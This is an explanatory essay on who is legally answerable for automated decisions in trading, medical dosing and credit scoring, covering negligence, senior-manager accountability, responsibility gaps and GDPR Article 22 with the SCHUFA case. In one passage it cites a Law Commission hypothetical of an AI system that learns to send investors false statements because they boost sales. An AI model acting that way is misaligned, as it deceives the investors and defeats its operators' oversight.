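# Legal requirements for human personal responsibility over automated decisions in finance and medicine

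## What does it mean to be legally responsible for an automated decision?

Banks, investment firms and hospitals use software to propose decisions that people used to work out themselves, such as which shares to sell, whom to refuse a loan, what a scan shows and how much of a drug to give. The law often requires a human to make the final decision, or to answer for the system that made it. A *responsible person* here is an identifiable human whom the law lets others question, sanction or sue over a decision or a system. Software that only proposes or ranks options while a human formally decides is *decision support*. A *solely automated decision* is one in which no human takes part in a way that the law counts as real. The rules differ between finance and medicine and from country to country, mostly over what the human has to do and what happens to that person when the machine was wrong.

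Two invented cases make the rules easier to compare. In the first, an investment firm holds shares in a company for a pension fund, and a program proposes selling 400,000 of them. The company has just split each share into two, which halved the share price but left the total value of the fund's holding unchanged. The program has treated the drop as a crash. Selling so many shares at once pushes the price down, and the fund loses money. In the second, hospital software recommends a dose of a blood-thinning drug based on a patient's age, weight and test results. Somebody has entered the weight in pounds instead of kilograms, so a 70-kilogram patient is recorded as weighing 154 kilograms, and the recommended dose is more than double the correct one. Too much of the drug causes bleeding. A careful person with a few minutes and the right information could have found either mistake.

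### Deciding, approving, supervising

What the trader or the doctor can do about the mistake depends on their role in relation to the software. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out a scale of five human roles, from using AI as a tool to watching it run. Most of the legal difficulty arises in the last three roles.

A human who *decides on advice* sees only a recommendation, and the trader still has to write the sell order or the doctor the prescription. A human who *approves* only has to confirm an order or prescription that is already filled in. The two look similar on a screen, but only the first requires the doctor to think of a dose. A human who *supervises* watches a program act within limits someone set earlier, such as selling a block of shares in slices through the afternoon or adjusting a drip as new blood results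 arrive. The human can step in, but some of the harm may have happened by then. A drug already in the bloodstream is harder to reverse than a share sale, which the firm can undo by buying the shares back, at a price.

One person can pass through these positions in a single transaction. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped and created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to an algorithm that would sell it in portions over the rest of the day. Better Regulation reports that the trader could override the pop-up warnings about the amount, and cancelled the order only after $1.4 billion of shares had been sold. The first mistake was human rather than a bad machine proposal, but the same trader decided to sell, faced warnings that he or she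 could dismiss, and then supervised a sale in progress.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, can make the human's part ineffective in any of the three positions. The human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14* as it stood in July 2026, defines the bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system, the Act's term for systems whose uses carry stricter duties. The article requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that this focus on providers does too little about two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it.

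*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, distinguishes automation bias from *automation complacency*, in which an operator comes to assume that a good system is infallible and watches it less. For example, a doctor shows automation bias by trusting a system's recommended dose over the patient's condition, while a nurse who stops checking a drip that has run well for months shows complacency.

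### Five meanings of "responsible"

When a fund has lost its money or a patient is bleeding after an automated decision, "Who is responsible?" can mean any of five questions, and each can have a different legal answer.

They may be asking who had the authority to decide. That was the doctor with the right to prescribe the dose, and the trader whose mandate covered a sale of that size. Or they may want an explanation. The patient can ask the doctor which factors he or she considered, and a regulator can ask the trader the same. The answer may explain little if the real reason is that the software recommended it. The Law Commission raises this problem for public authorities, which must sometimes give reasons for their decisions. An official who relied on an opaque system may be unable to give adequate reasons, even though a human formally made the decision.

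Compensation is money paid to the person harmed, often by an employer or insurer who had no part in the decision. A regulator's sanction does not compensate the victim. A medical regulator can take away a doctor's licence, and a financial regulator can fine a firm or an individual, whether or not anybody sues. After the Citigroup sale, the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33,880,000, partly for breach of its rule on algorithmic trading. Both fines were for weak systems and controls.

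Criminal responsibility is the hardest of the five to establish, because most offences require a state of mind as well as an act. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors. The system learns to make false statements because they increase sales, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly, but nobody at the company knew of any particular false statement. To be reckless, a person must be aware of a risk and unreasonably decide to take it, which a prosecutor might struggle to prove against a company that had tested its system. Investors could therefore be deceived without anyone having committed the offence.

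One person can also bear several of these burdens for a single act. Some lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that an AI system made up. The Law Commission thinks they have almost certainly broken their professional rules. They may also owe damages for negligence and risk being in contempt of court.

### Who pays: the basic rules

Compensation has the most developed law of the five. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement sets out how existing English private law applies to AI and proposes no reform.

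*Negligence* is the main basis for a claim where no contract applies. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. American law requires much the same elements, which the California Legislature's analysis of an AI bill lists as duty, breach, causation and damage.

The *standard of care* is the conduct expected of a competent professional, and courts work it out from expert evidence and the guidance of professional bodies. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the Taskforce's drafting, summarises its view of how this standard applies to users of AI. A professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, skipping due diligence or failing to check the output. A doctor who confirms a dose without checking the recorded weight is clearly at risk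 of being found negligent. But a professional may also be negligent for *not* using AI where a competent colleague would have, so a doctor who works the dose out by hand and gets it wrong could one day face a complaint for not having used it.

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. A hospital pays for its doctor's wrongs, and a financial firm for its trader's. Because this liability depends on a human wrong, the hospital is not vicariously liable if the doctor acted reasonably in relying on the software. However, an NHS trust also owes patients a duty of its own, which it cannot escape by blaming a developer.

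*Strict liability* requires no proof of fault. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for defective products, but Whittaker reports that software on its own is unlikely to count as "goods". In the hospital example, the Act probably covers a dosing program built into an infusion pump but not the same program on a ward computer. The Act does not help the pension fund, because it covers injury and damage to property, not money lost on a trade. The Law Commission intends to review the position of software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

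### Why the machine cannot answer for itself

The software cannot bear any of this responsibility. AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The trading program has no assets to pay the fund and no licence to lose, and a criminal court would look for the knowledge or intent of a legal person. Vicarious liability does not solve this, because it makes an employer liable for another person's wrong, and the program is not a person.

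A legal person does not have to be human. Companies have legal personality, and the Law Commission points out that a river in New Zealand and temples in India have a form of it too. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties, such as being able to own property, make contracts and be sued, and a legal system can give some or all of them to whatever it chooses. The Law Commission considers doing so for advanced AI. An AI system that could be liable might fill the gap where no human is liable. However, developers might use it to avoid liability themselves, and a judgment against it would be worthless unless it held assets. The Law Commission makes no proposal, and doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant one.

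Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists statutes in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts Tennessee as a fourth. California instead limits what defendants can argue. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Other defences remain available, so a Californian investment firm could not argue that its program acted by itself, but could still try to show that nobody could have foreseen the error.

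### Three legal designs

A human or a company therefore has to carry the burden, and lawmakers have to settle which one, and at what point.

They can *reserve the decision to a human*. The recommended dose then has no effect until a licensed prescriber orders the drug. A similar rule for the shares would keep the order from reaching the exchange until a trader had approved it. Article 14 of the AI Act contains an especially strict version, which covers remote biometric identification rather than finance or medicine. Nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

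Reserving a decision to a human requires a moment at which somebody decides. This works when a human approves a system's decision or decides on its advice, but it cannot work when the human supervises a system that acts on its own. For example, a self-adjusting drip would be illegal if a doctor had to order every change of dose. Reserving the decision also achieves very little if the human merely signs, so legislators and regulators add some test of *meaningful human involvement*, which is review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome.

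Lawmakers can instead *name a person who answers for the system*. The UK's Senior Managers Regime is the leading example in finance. As Mills describes it, firms assign each key area of the business to a senior manager approved by the FCA, and a formal document records what that manager answers for. The manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area, and can be held responsible without having seen the order for 400,000 shares. The FCA would want to know whether anyone had tested the program on share splits, whether it limited order size, and who was reading the alerts. A hospital version would name one clinician to answer for the dosing software on every ward, and that clinician would have to explain why the software accepted an implausible weight without a query.

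Holding a senior manager responsible works even when nobody reviews the individual decision, which makes the approach attractive as more people move into supervising automated decisions. But Mills expects that meaningful human control will become difficult to demonstrate in those roles, even though accountability stays clear on paper. Sanctioning the senior manager also does not compensate the pension fund.

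The remaining design is to *leave courts to decide who was at fault after harm occurs*. No rule specifies in advance who must look at the order or the dose. The fund sues the firm, mainly under their contract. The patient sues the hospital, and the court considers whether a competent doctor would have noticed that the chart listed 154 kilograms for someone who weighed less than half that.

The Taskforce thinks English law can assign responsibility for harm caused by AI. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that "in the real world there's a user" who decided to deploy the AI, and that this use is usually what causes the harm. The Law Commission is less confident. In its example, a thoroughly tested household robot injures an infant and nobody can find out why. The injury could count as foreseeable, since even a very small risk can, but if the makers took every reasonable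 precaution, they breached no duty and the family may get nothing. The two positions are closer than they look, because Lavy is probably right that there is nearly always somebody to sue, and the Law Commission worries that the defendant may not have been at fault. The Law Commission concedes that careful people also cause harm without being liable when no machine is involved, so whether the law needs to change is open to argument.

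Proving the fault is the more practical difficulty. A weight entered in the wrong units is easy to find in the records. If the fault lay inside a trained model, the patient would need expensive experts to find it, and the developer might withhold the technical details as trade secrets.

Lawmakers can combine these designs, and in the UK both examples fall under two of them. A licensed prescriber has to order the drug, and the patient can sue afterwards. The fund can go to court over the share sale, and the FCA can pursue the senior manager.

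## Why insist that a named person answer for a machine's proposal?

A country could let hospitals and investment firms run whatever software they chose and make them pay for any harm it caused, without holding a named person responsible. The arguments for also requiring a named person concern prevention, explanation, blame and respect for the person affected by the decision. They do not all support the same rule, and some apply better to the manager who chose the software than to the trader or doctor who approved its proposal.

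### Deterrence

A program has nothing to lose, so a sanction can make decisions more careful only if it falls on a human, or on a company whose losses also hurt its owners and managers.

How much care the threat buys is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take a trader who has to approve a program's orders, and let *c* be what a proper check costs the trader in time and effort. The trader gains from checking when

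*p* × *q* × *d* × *S* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the proposal is wrong and *q* is the chance that a check finds the error, so *p* × *q* is the chance that checking prevents a mistake. *d* is the chance that somebody would trace the harm to the trader if the mistake went through, and *S* is the sanction, including lost earnings and any fine.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of proposals are wrong, that a check finds half the errors, that investigators trace one harmful error in ten to the trader, and that the sanction is £50,000. Checking a proposal is then worth £50 to the trader (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × £50,000), so a £20 check is worth making. If the developer improves the program until only 0.2% of its proposals are wrong, the same check is worth only £5 to the trader, who stops checking. But if each error does £200,000 of harm, the check is still worth £200 to society (0.002 × 0.5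 × £200,000), ten times its cost.

| Proposals that are wrong | Value of a check to the trader | Value of a check to society | Does the trader make a £20 check? | Errors that get through in 10,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £50 | £2,000 | Yes | 100 |
| 0.9% | £22.50 | £900 | Yes | 45 |
| 0.7% | £17.50 | £700 | No | 70 |
| 0.2% | £5 | £200 | No | 20 |

A better program can therefore do more damage. When the error rate falls from 0.9% to 0.7%, the trader gives up checking, and the number of errors that get through rises from 45 to 70. Further improvement reduces that number again, so a very accurate unchecked program still lets through fewer errors than a mediocre checked one. But even when only 20 errors remain, checking would catch ten of them, preventing £2 million of harm for £200,000 worth of effort. The trader in this example stops checking when the error rate falls to 0.8%,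 although checking remains worth its cost to society until the rate falls to 0.02%.

To keep the trader checking at an error rate of 0.2%, a regulator would have to quadruple the sanction to £200,000 or quadruple the chance of tracing the harm, perhaps by making firms record who looked at what and for how long. At 0.02%, the sanction for one missed check would have to reach £200,000 even if investigators traced every error. Few traders or junior doctors could pay that, so fear of punishment alone is unlikely to keep people checking a machine that is nearly always right.

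An employer can also plant errors among the proposals and stop them before they reach the market or the patient. If one proposal in a hundred is a planted error, and the employer notices every one the trader approves, the prospect of losing £4,000 of bonus is just enough to justify the £20 check.

The formula also treats all proposals alike, whereas real reviewers can single out unusual ones, such as an order to sell 400,000 shares the morning after the price has halved. If orders like that are wrong one time in ten, checking them is worth £250 to the trader, however accurate the program is on average. But reviewers can only do this when they can see that a proposal is unusual. A doctor whose screen shows the recommended dose but not the recorded weight has no reason to single out that patient. The formula also ignores that some doctors will check anyway because they care what happens to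 the patient.

### Someone who must give reasons

Writers on technology often treat responsibility as a question of who is liable for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* objects that this overlooks much of what is useful in the idea, and cites philosophers such as Helen Nissenbaum, who stress *answerability*. A person is answerable when others can demand an account of what they did and why.

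Although current AI systems can write a fluent account of their own recommendations, a doctor can be held responsible for an explanation in ways that a dosing program cannot. A doctor who gives a false explanation to a medical regulator can lose the right to practise, and a patient's lawyer can question the doctor in court.

The argument is weakest for the opaque systems that worry the Law Commission, because the doctor may have no reason to offer beyond the program's recommendation. But sometimes that is nearly good enough. Doctors rely every day on laboratory tests that they could not perform themselves, and they can fairly be expected to explain only why relying on the result made sense for this patient. The doctor in the dosing case does not need to know how the program works, only that the dose depends on weight and that the weight on the chart is absurd.

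### The person being judged

France wrote a different concern into law early. The final text of its data law, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), opens by declaring that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Article 2 covers decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour. Courts could not base these decisions on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Officials and private companies could use such processing, but not as the *sole* basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them.

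The law took effect as an act of 6 January 1978. The consolidated version of the *Loi relative à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1978) in JORF, the official gazette, shows that Parliament rewrote Article 2 in 2004. Current European data-protection law contains a similar rule.

The 1978 wording of Article 2 covers only decisions that assess a person's behaviour. A bank that refused a loan purely on a computed profile of the applicant's habits would have broken it. Neither of the invented cases falls under it, because the share sale involves no assessment of a person and the dose calculation is based on the patient's body rather than behaviour.

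One reason human involvement matters to a loan applicant is that a human can listen. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that a program can process only the kinds of data its makers equipped it to receive. If an applicant missed three payments while unconscious in hospital, a bank employee can take that in even if the form has no box for it.

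The same post concedes that human lenders make mistakes and may be biased against people of colour, and adds that programs often pick up the same bias from records of past human decisions. So a human in the process does not guarantee a fairer answer, and an applicant might sensibly prefer a well-tested program to a prejudiced banker. Respecting applicants here means treating them as people who can reply, and the right to contest in Article 3 does more to achieve this than a signature. An employee with the power to change the answer would be enough to satisfy that right, even if nobody could punish that employee.

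### Too many people, or nobody

In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that reliance on computers was eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates the four barriers she identified. Developers excuse their errors as unavoidable "bugs". People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Companies own software without accepting liability for it. Many people contribute to a system, which makes it hard to attribute responsibility to any of them. Nissenbaum called this the problem of *many hands*.

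Her example of many hands was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A software error could make the display show that no dose had been delivered, leading the technician to repeat it. Several programmers and executives had some part in the machine. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching project, the US Food and Drug Administration later restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

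Several people contributed to the error in the blood-thinner case too. One person typed the weight, another approved the dose, a developer let the program accept 154 kilograms without a query, and a manager bought the program. Each can blame the others. If the hospital has named someone in advance to answer for the software, that person cannot plausibly say it was somebody else's job, and has a reason to ask about units before any patient bleeds. The risk is that everyone else, including the developer, becomes less careful because a named doctor will answer for the software. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, takes the opposite approach to harms that many agents cause together, and models responsibility for them on strict liability instead of looking for the agent at fault.

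Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), worried about the reverse problem, in which nobody had enough control to be responsible. He starts from the condition that a responsible person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by setting out what the machine will do. The user is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as described, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't.

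A machine that learns breaks this arrangement. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, not as rules that a programmer can read and correct. If it keeps learning while in use, it has to try things out, and some of those trials will be mistakes. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concludes that it is unjust to blame the maker or the user for such events, which leaves a *responsibility gap*.

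Matthias argues in a footnote that having an expert check every output, which he calls the "trivial solution", would not close the gap. His example is a program that finds lung cancer in biopsy images. The program is meant for places that have no pathologist, he says, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. His argument is right about a remote clinic but much less persuasive about a city hospital, where a pathologist may use the program to work faster and can still look at the slide.

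Matthias makes a stronger case about speed. Nobody can supervise in real time a controller running 16 lifts across 90 floors, or an algorithm that splits a share order into thousands of small trades. Making a trader answer for each small trade would mean blaming the trader for something they couldn't control. But people at the firm did control whether to install the algorithm, how much it could sell and who could switch it off, so much of the responsibility gap closes if they answer for deploying the system. Matthias himself allows that a maker might be responsible for selling a risky lift without proper warnings.

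Appointing a responsible person beforehand does not close the whole responsibility gap, because a carefully tested system can still fail in a way that nobody had reason to expect and nobody could control. Societies already live with such failures. Matthias observes that if an engineer loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and everyone shares the cost.

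### The wish to blame someone

Sharing the cost does not satisfy people who want somebody punished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) separates the demand for compensation from the demand for punishment. Vicarious liability, strict liability or a public insurance fund can fill gaps in compensation fairly easily. Punishment is harder. Danaher argues that people look for a culpable wrongdoer when harm occurs, and that autonomous machines will cause more of the harm. The machines lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and their makers often neither intended the harm nor took a reckless risk of it. People will therefore look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it, which Danaher calls a *retribution gap*.

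The psychological evidence for the first step includes experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms, even when doing so left the punishers worse off. In other experiments, people based punishment more on how blameworthy the offender was than on how well it would deter. Danaher also cites the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when much of the public still wanted individual bankers punished after banks were fined.

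A believer in retribution could reply that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this and says the problem is that people want someone punished when nobody deserves it. This may tempt them to find a scapegoat or make them lose trust in the courts. It might also give opponents of retributive punishment a chance to argue for a better approach.

Danaher is writing about highly autonomous machines. With decision support, a human has always approved the proposal, so angry people have someone to blame, whether or not that person deserves it. On Danaher's account, retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A tired doctor who missed one wrong weight was probably guilty only of ordinary negligence. The wish to blame someone is therefore a poor reason to name that doctor and a fairly good reason to protect him or her.

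Danaher also considers punishing the senior managers of companies that release autonomous machines, much as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. Doing so would encourage caution, and managers would know the terms in advance. But the military precedent is uncomfortable, because the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of the crimes. The British test of reasonable steps is more lenient, because a senior manager who took those steps is not at fault.

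### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) calls a human operator a *moral crumple zone* when they have little control but take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, which stalled the plane. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft,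 but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

Elish traces part of this to the rules. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the computer does. The certification standards count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A hospital could easily create the same problem by buying a program certified on the assumption that a doctor reviews every dose, then giving the doctor ten seconds to do it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes Patriot missile operators who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with confusing displays and too little training.

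Elish was writing about public blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. The Flight 447 court case has since gone against the pattern she described. A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, finding errors of "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court reversed the acquittal, convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports. Both said they would appeal. A court can therefore hold companies responsible instead of the people closest to the accident, though here it took almost 17 years. In the Therac-25 cases the technicians mostly escaped blame, and Elish suggests that this was partly because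 the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer.

Elish still thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. She objects to choosing the person by how close they were to the accident. A law can address this objection by requiring that the approver's involvement be meaningful, or by naming instead the person who decided how many doses each doctor would have to review in an hour.

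Blame can also make people too careful. In the trading example, at an error rate of 0.2%, approving an order unchecked exposes the trader to an expected loss of £10. Checking it costs £20 and still leaves an expected loss of £5. Refusing it exposes the trader to no loss if nobody investigates refusals, so a trader who thought only of the sanction would refuse everything. In medicine that would be dangerous, since a patient who needs a blood thinner and does not get one may have a stroke. The remedy is to judge refusals by the same standard as approvals, as negligence law can do when a doctor withholds treatment that a competent colleague would have given. Danaher similarly fears that manufacturers might delay a self-driving car that would have saved lives.

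### Why not just make the firm pay?

An economist would naturally respond to these difficulties by making the firm pay instead of the trader. The pension fund would then be more likely to recover its money, because it would not have to work out which employee was at fault. If the firm expects to pay the full £200,000 for nine errors in ten, a check at the 0.2% error rate is worth £180 to it, so it will willingly spend £20 on one. An even better option is for the firm to repair the program, which no trader at the approval screen has the budget to order. A £100,000 correction that stops the program misreading share splits pays for itself by preventing a single error.

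This seems to need only a solvent firm and a realistic bill to compensate victims and get software repaired, but neither is certain. A start-up with few assets can go bankrupt and leave the victim unpaid. The French court fined Airbus and Air France €225,000 each, the legal maximum, which is less than €1,000 per person killed for each company. DW calls the amount symbolic, although the conviction damages both companies' reputations.

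When the firm pays, the people who took the risk are also affected only indirectly. An executive may save money by cutting the time for checks, collect a bonus and leave before the losses appear, so that the shareholders pay for them. That is a good reason to hold the executive personally responsible as well as the firm, but a much weaker reason to hold the trader responsible, since the trader did not set the timetable. The type of sanction also matters, because a firm can make up an employee's lost income but cannot serve an industry ban for them.

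## When does a human's approval count as a human decision?

Suppose the applicant who missed three payments while unconscious in hospital asks a bank for €5,000. A credit agency's program has given her a low score based on her record, and the bank's own software recommends refusal. A loan officer glances at the recommendation and clicks "refuse". European law may treat that click as a human decision, depending on what the officer could do and usually does, whereas under American federal law it makes no difference whether anybody clicked.

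### What Article 22 prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), reads this right as a prohibition, so a bank can break it even if the applicant never objects.

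There are three exceptions. A bank may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant must be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in. The CJEU expects national laws that authorise automated decisions to provide the same rights.

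Article 22 is stricter about sensitive information such as health data, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The bank's program therefore probably may not consider the applicant's time in hospital unless she explicitly agrees, even though that is the fact that would help her most.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not guarantee that a human will decide on a loan. An online lender that can rely on the contract exception may refuse an applicant automatically and provide a human only when she asks for one. The exception requires automation to be "necessary" for the contract, and lenders and regulators disagree about when it is. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data-protection regulators interpreted the word narrowly, so that a lender with a less intrusive way of reaching the same decision cannot claim necessity.

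In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle that argument in the lenders' favour, so that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The package's changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR have met more resistance. In May, Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) described them as considerably more contested, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, was still a compromise draft for governments to discuss. Article 22 had not changed by then, and German commentary from November 2026 still treats it as a prohibition, so the original wording very probably still applies.

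### A token gesture

A bank cannot avoid Article 22, which covers "solely" automated decisions, just by putting a loan officer between the score and the refusal. Under the regulators' test, as summarised by Silveira (2023) in *Automated individual decision-making and profiling*, a bank cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and the oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and has to consider all the relevant data. If the officer routinely applies the score without influencing the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated.

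An officer could fail this test in several ways. The screen may show only the score, leaving the officer nothing else to consider. The officer may have the whole file, but bank policy may forbid lending to anyone below the cut-off. Or the officer may have both the file and the authority to lend below the cut-off, but have to meet a target that leaves no time to use either.

The regulators did not set a minimum review time or a minimum share of overruled scores, and it is hard to see how they could have. An officer who agrees with 99% of the program's refusals may be rubber-stamping them or may be checking an excellent program. To tell which, a regulator would have to find out what the officer looked at, for how long, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the score. The same problem arises when a doctor signs a health insurer's computer-generated refusal. Passing the test also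 does not prove that the officer catches errors, which would have to be measured by experiment.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The regulators' test focuses on the person who reviews the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after Germany's dominant credit agency, the CJEU looked instead at the company that produced the score. This was the court's first judgment on Article 22.

In July 2018 a woman whom the court calls OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a service of the German lender TeamBank. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, calculated with a model made specially for EasyCredit's riskier customers. The bank labelled this score "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment. TeamBank refused the loan.

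OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to reveal which factors it had used or how much each one counted. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

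Noguera reports, in an introductory note to the judgment, that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan, though the CJEU's judgment does not mention the employee. Before the ruling, companies had generally understood that having a human take the last step kept them outside Article 22, however heavily that person relied on a score.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness. That calculation was solely automated, because SCHUFA's computers produced the score. The court then had to decide whether a score could significantly affect someone when a bank still had to act on it. It relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden judges that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws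 strongly" on it.

The Wiesbaden judges had noticed that low scores influenced lending decisions more than good ones did. JD Supra's *German court asks CJEU to clarify* explains that lenders could in principle depart from a score, and that some people with good scores were still refused. Bank staff therefore exercised some judgment, but mostly about applicants with good scores, so it did not help OQ.

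The court read the article this way mainly to close a gap in protection. When a decision is solely automated, the person affected has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could decline to provide this information because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe an explanation but could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also feared that companies could get around Article 22 by having an agency calculate the score and a lender formally make the decision.

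The judgment is narrower than it may look. The court did not hold that the bank employee's refusal was automated, and it left open whether the bank had broken any rule. Its reasoning also depends on the score coming from an agency separate from the bank. If a bank calculates its own scores, it already has the information the applicant wants, and much of the gap in legal protection disappears. The regulators' token-gesture test then matters more, although a court that found a score decisive "in almost all cases" probably would not accept an employee who always agreed with it as meaningful human involvement.

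### When does a lender draw strongly on a score?

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) welcomes the result but points out a practical difficulty. Suppose one bank refuses everybody with a score below 90%, and another weighs the score against income and savings. SCHUFA makes a decision about OQ when it sends her score of 85.96% to the first bank, but not when it sends the same score to the second. Yet an agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. The article suggests treating every credit score as a decision, regardless of how it is later used.

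The test was also hard for applicants to meet, because they cannot see how a bank reaches its decisions. German courts disagreed about how much proof applicants needed. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed in April 2025 that SCHUFA's scores were decisive because of its central place in the credit market, and awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. Appeal courts in Munich and Nuremberg instead required specific evidence that the score had determined each refusal, and dismissed claims that lacked it. They observed that German lending law also requires banks to consider income and assets.

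Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem on 21 October 2026, when it set aside the judgments in four cases and sent them back to Dresden for rehearing, as n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), applicants no longer need the bank's internal records to show that a SCHUFA score caused a refusal. Courts will presume that it did if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score.

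SCHUFA nevertheless presented the ruling as a victory, because people have no right to a detailed explanation of their score until it has harmed them. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to find out what companies do with one's data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The criticism is fair, because a person who learns about an error only after a refusal may already have lost the flat or car that the loan was for. The presumption is still a large improvement for anyone in OQ's position, since a bank employee's click would not by itself show that something other than the score was decisive.

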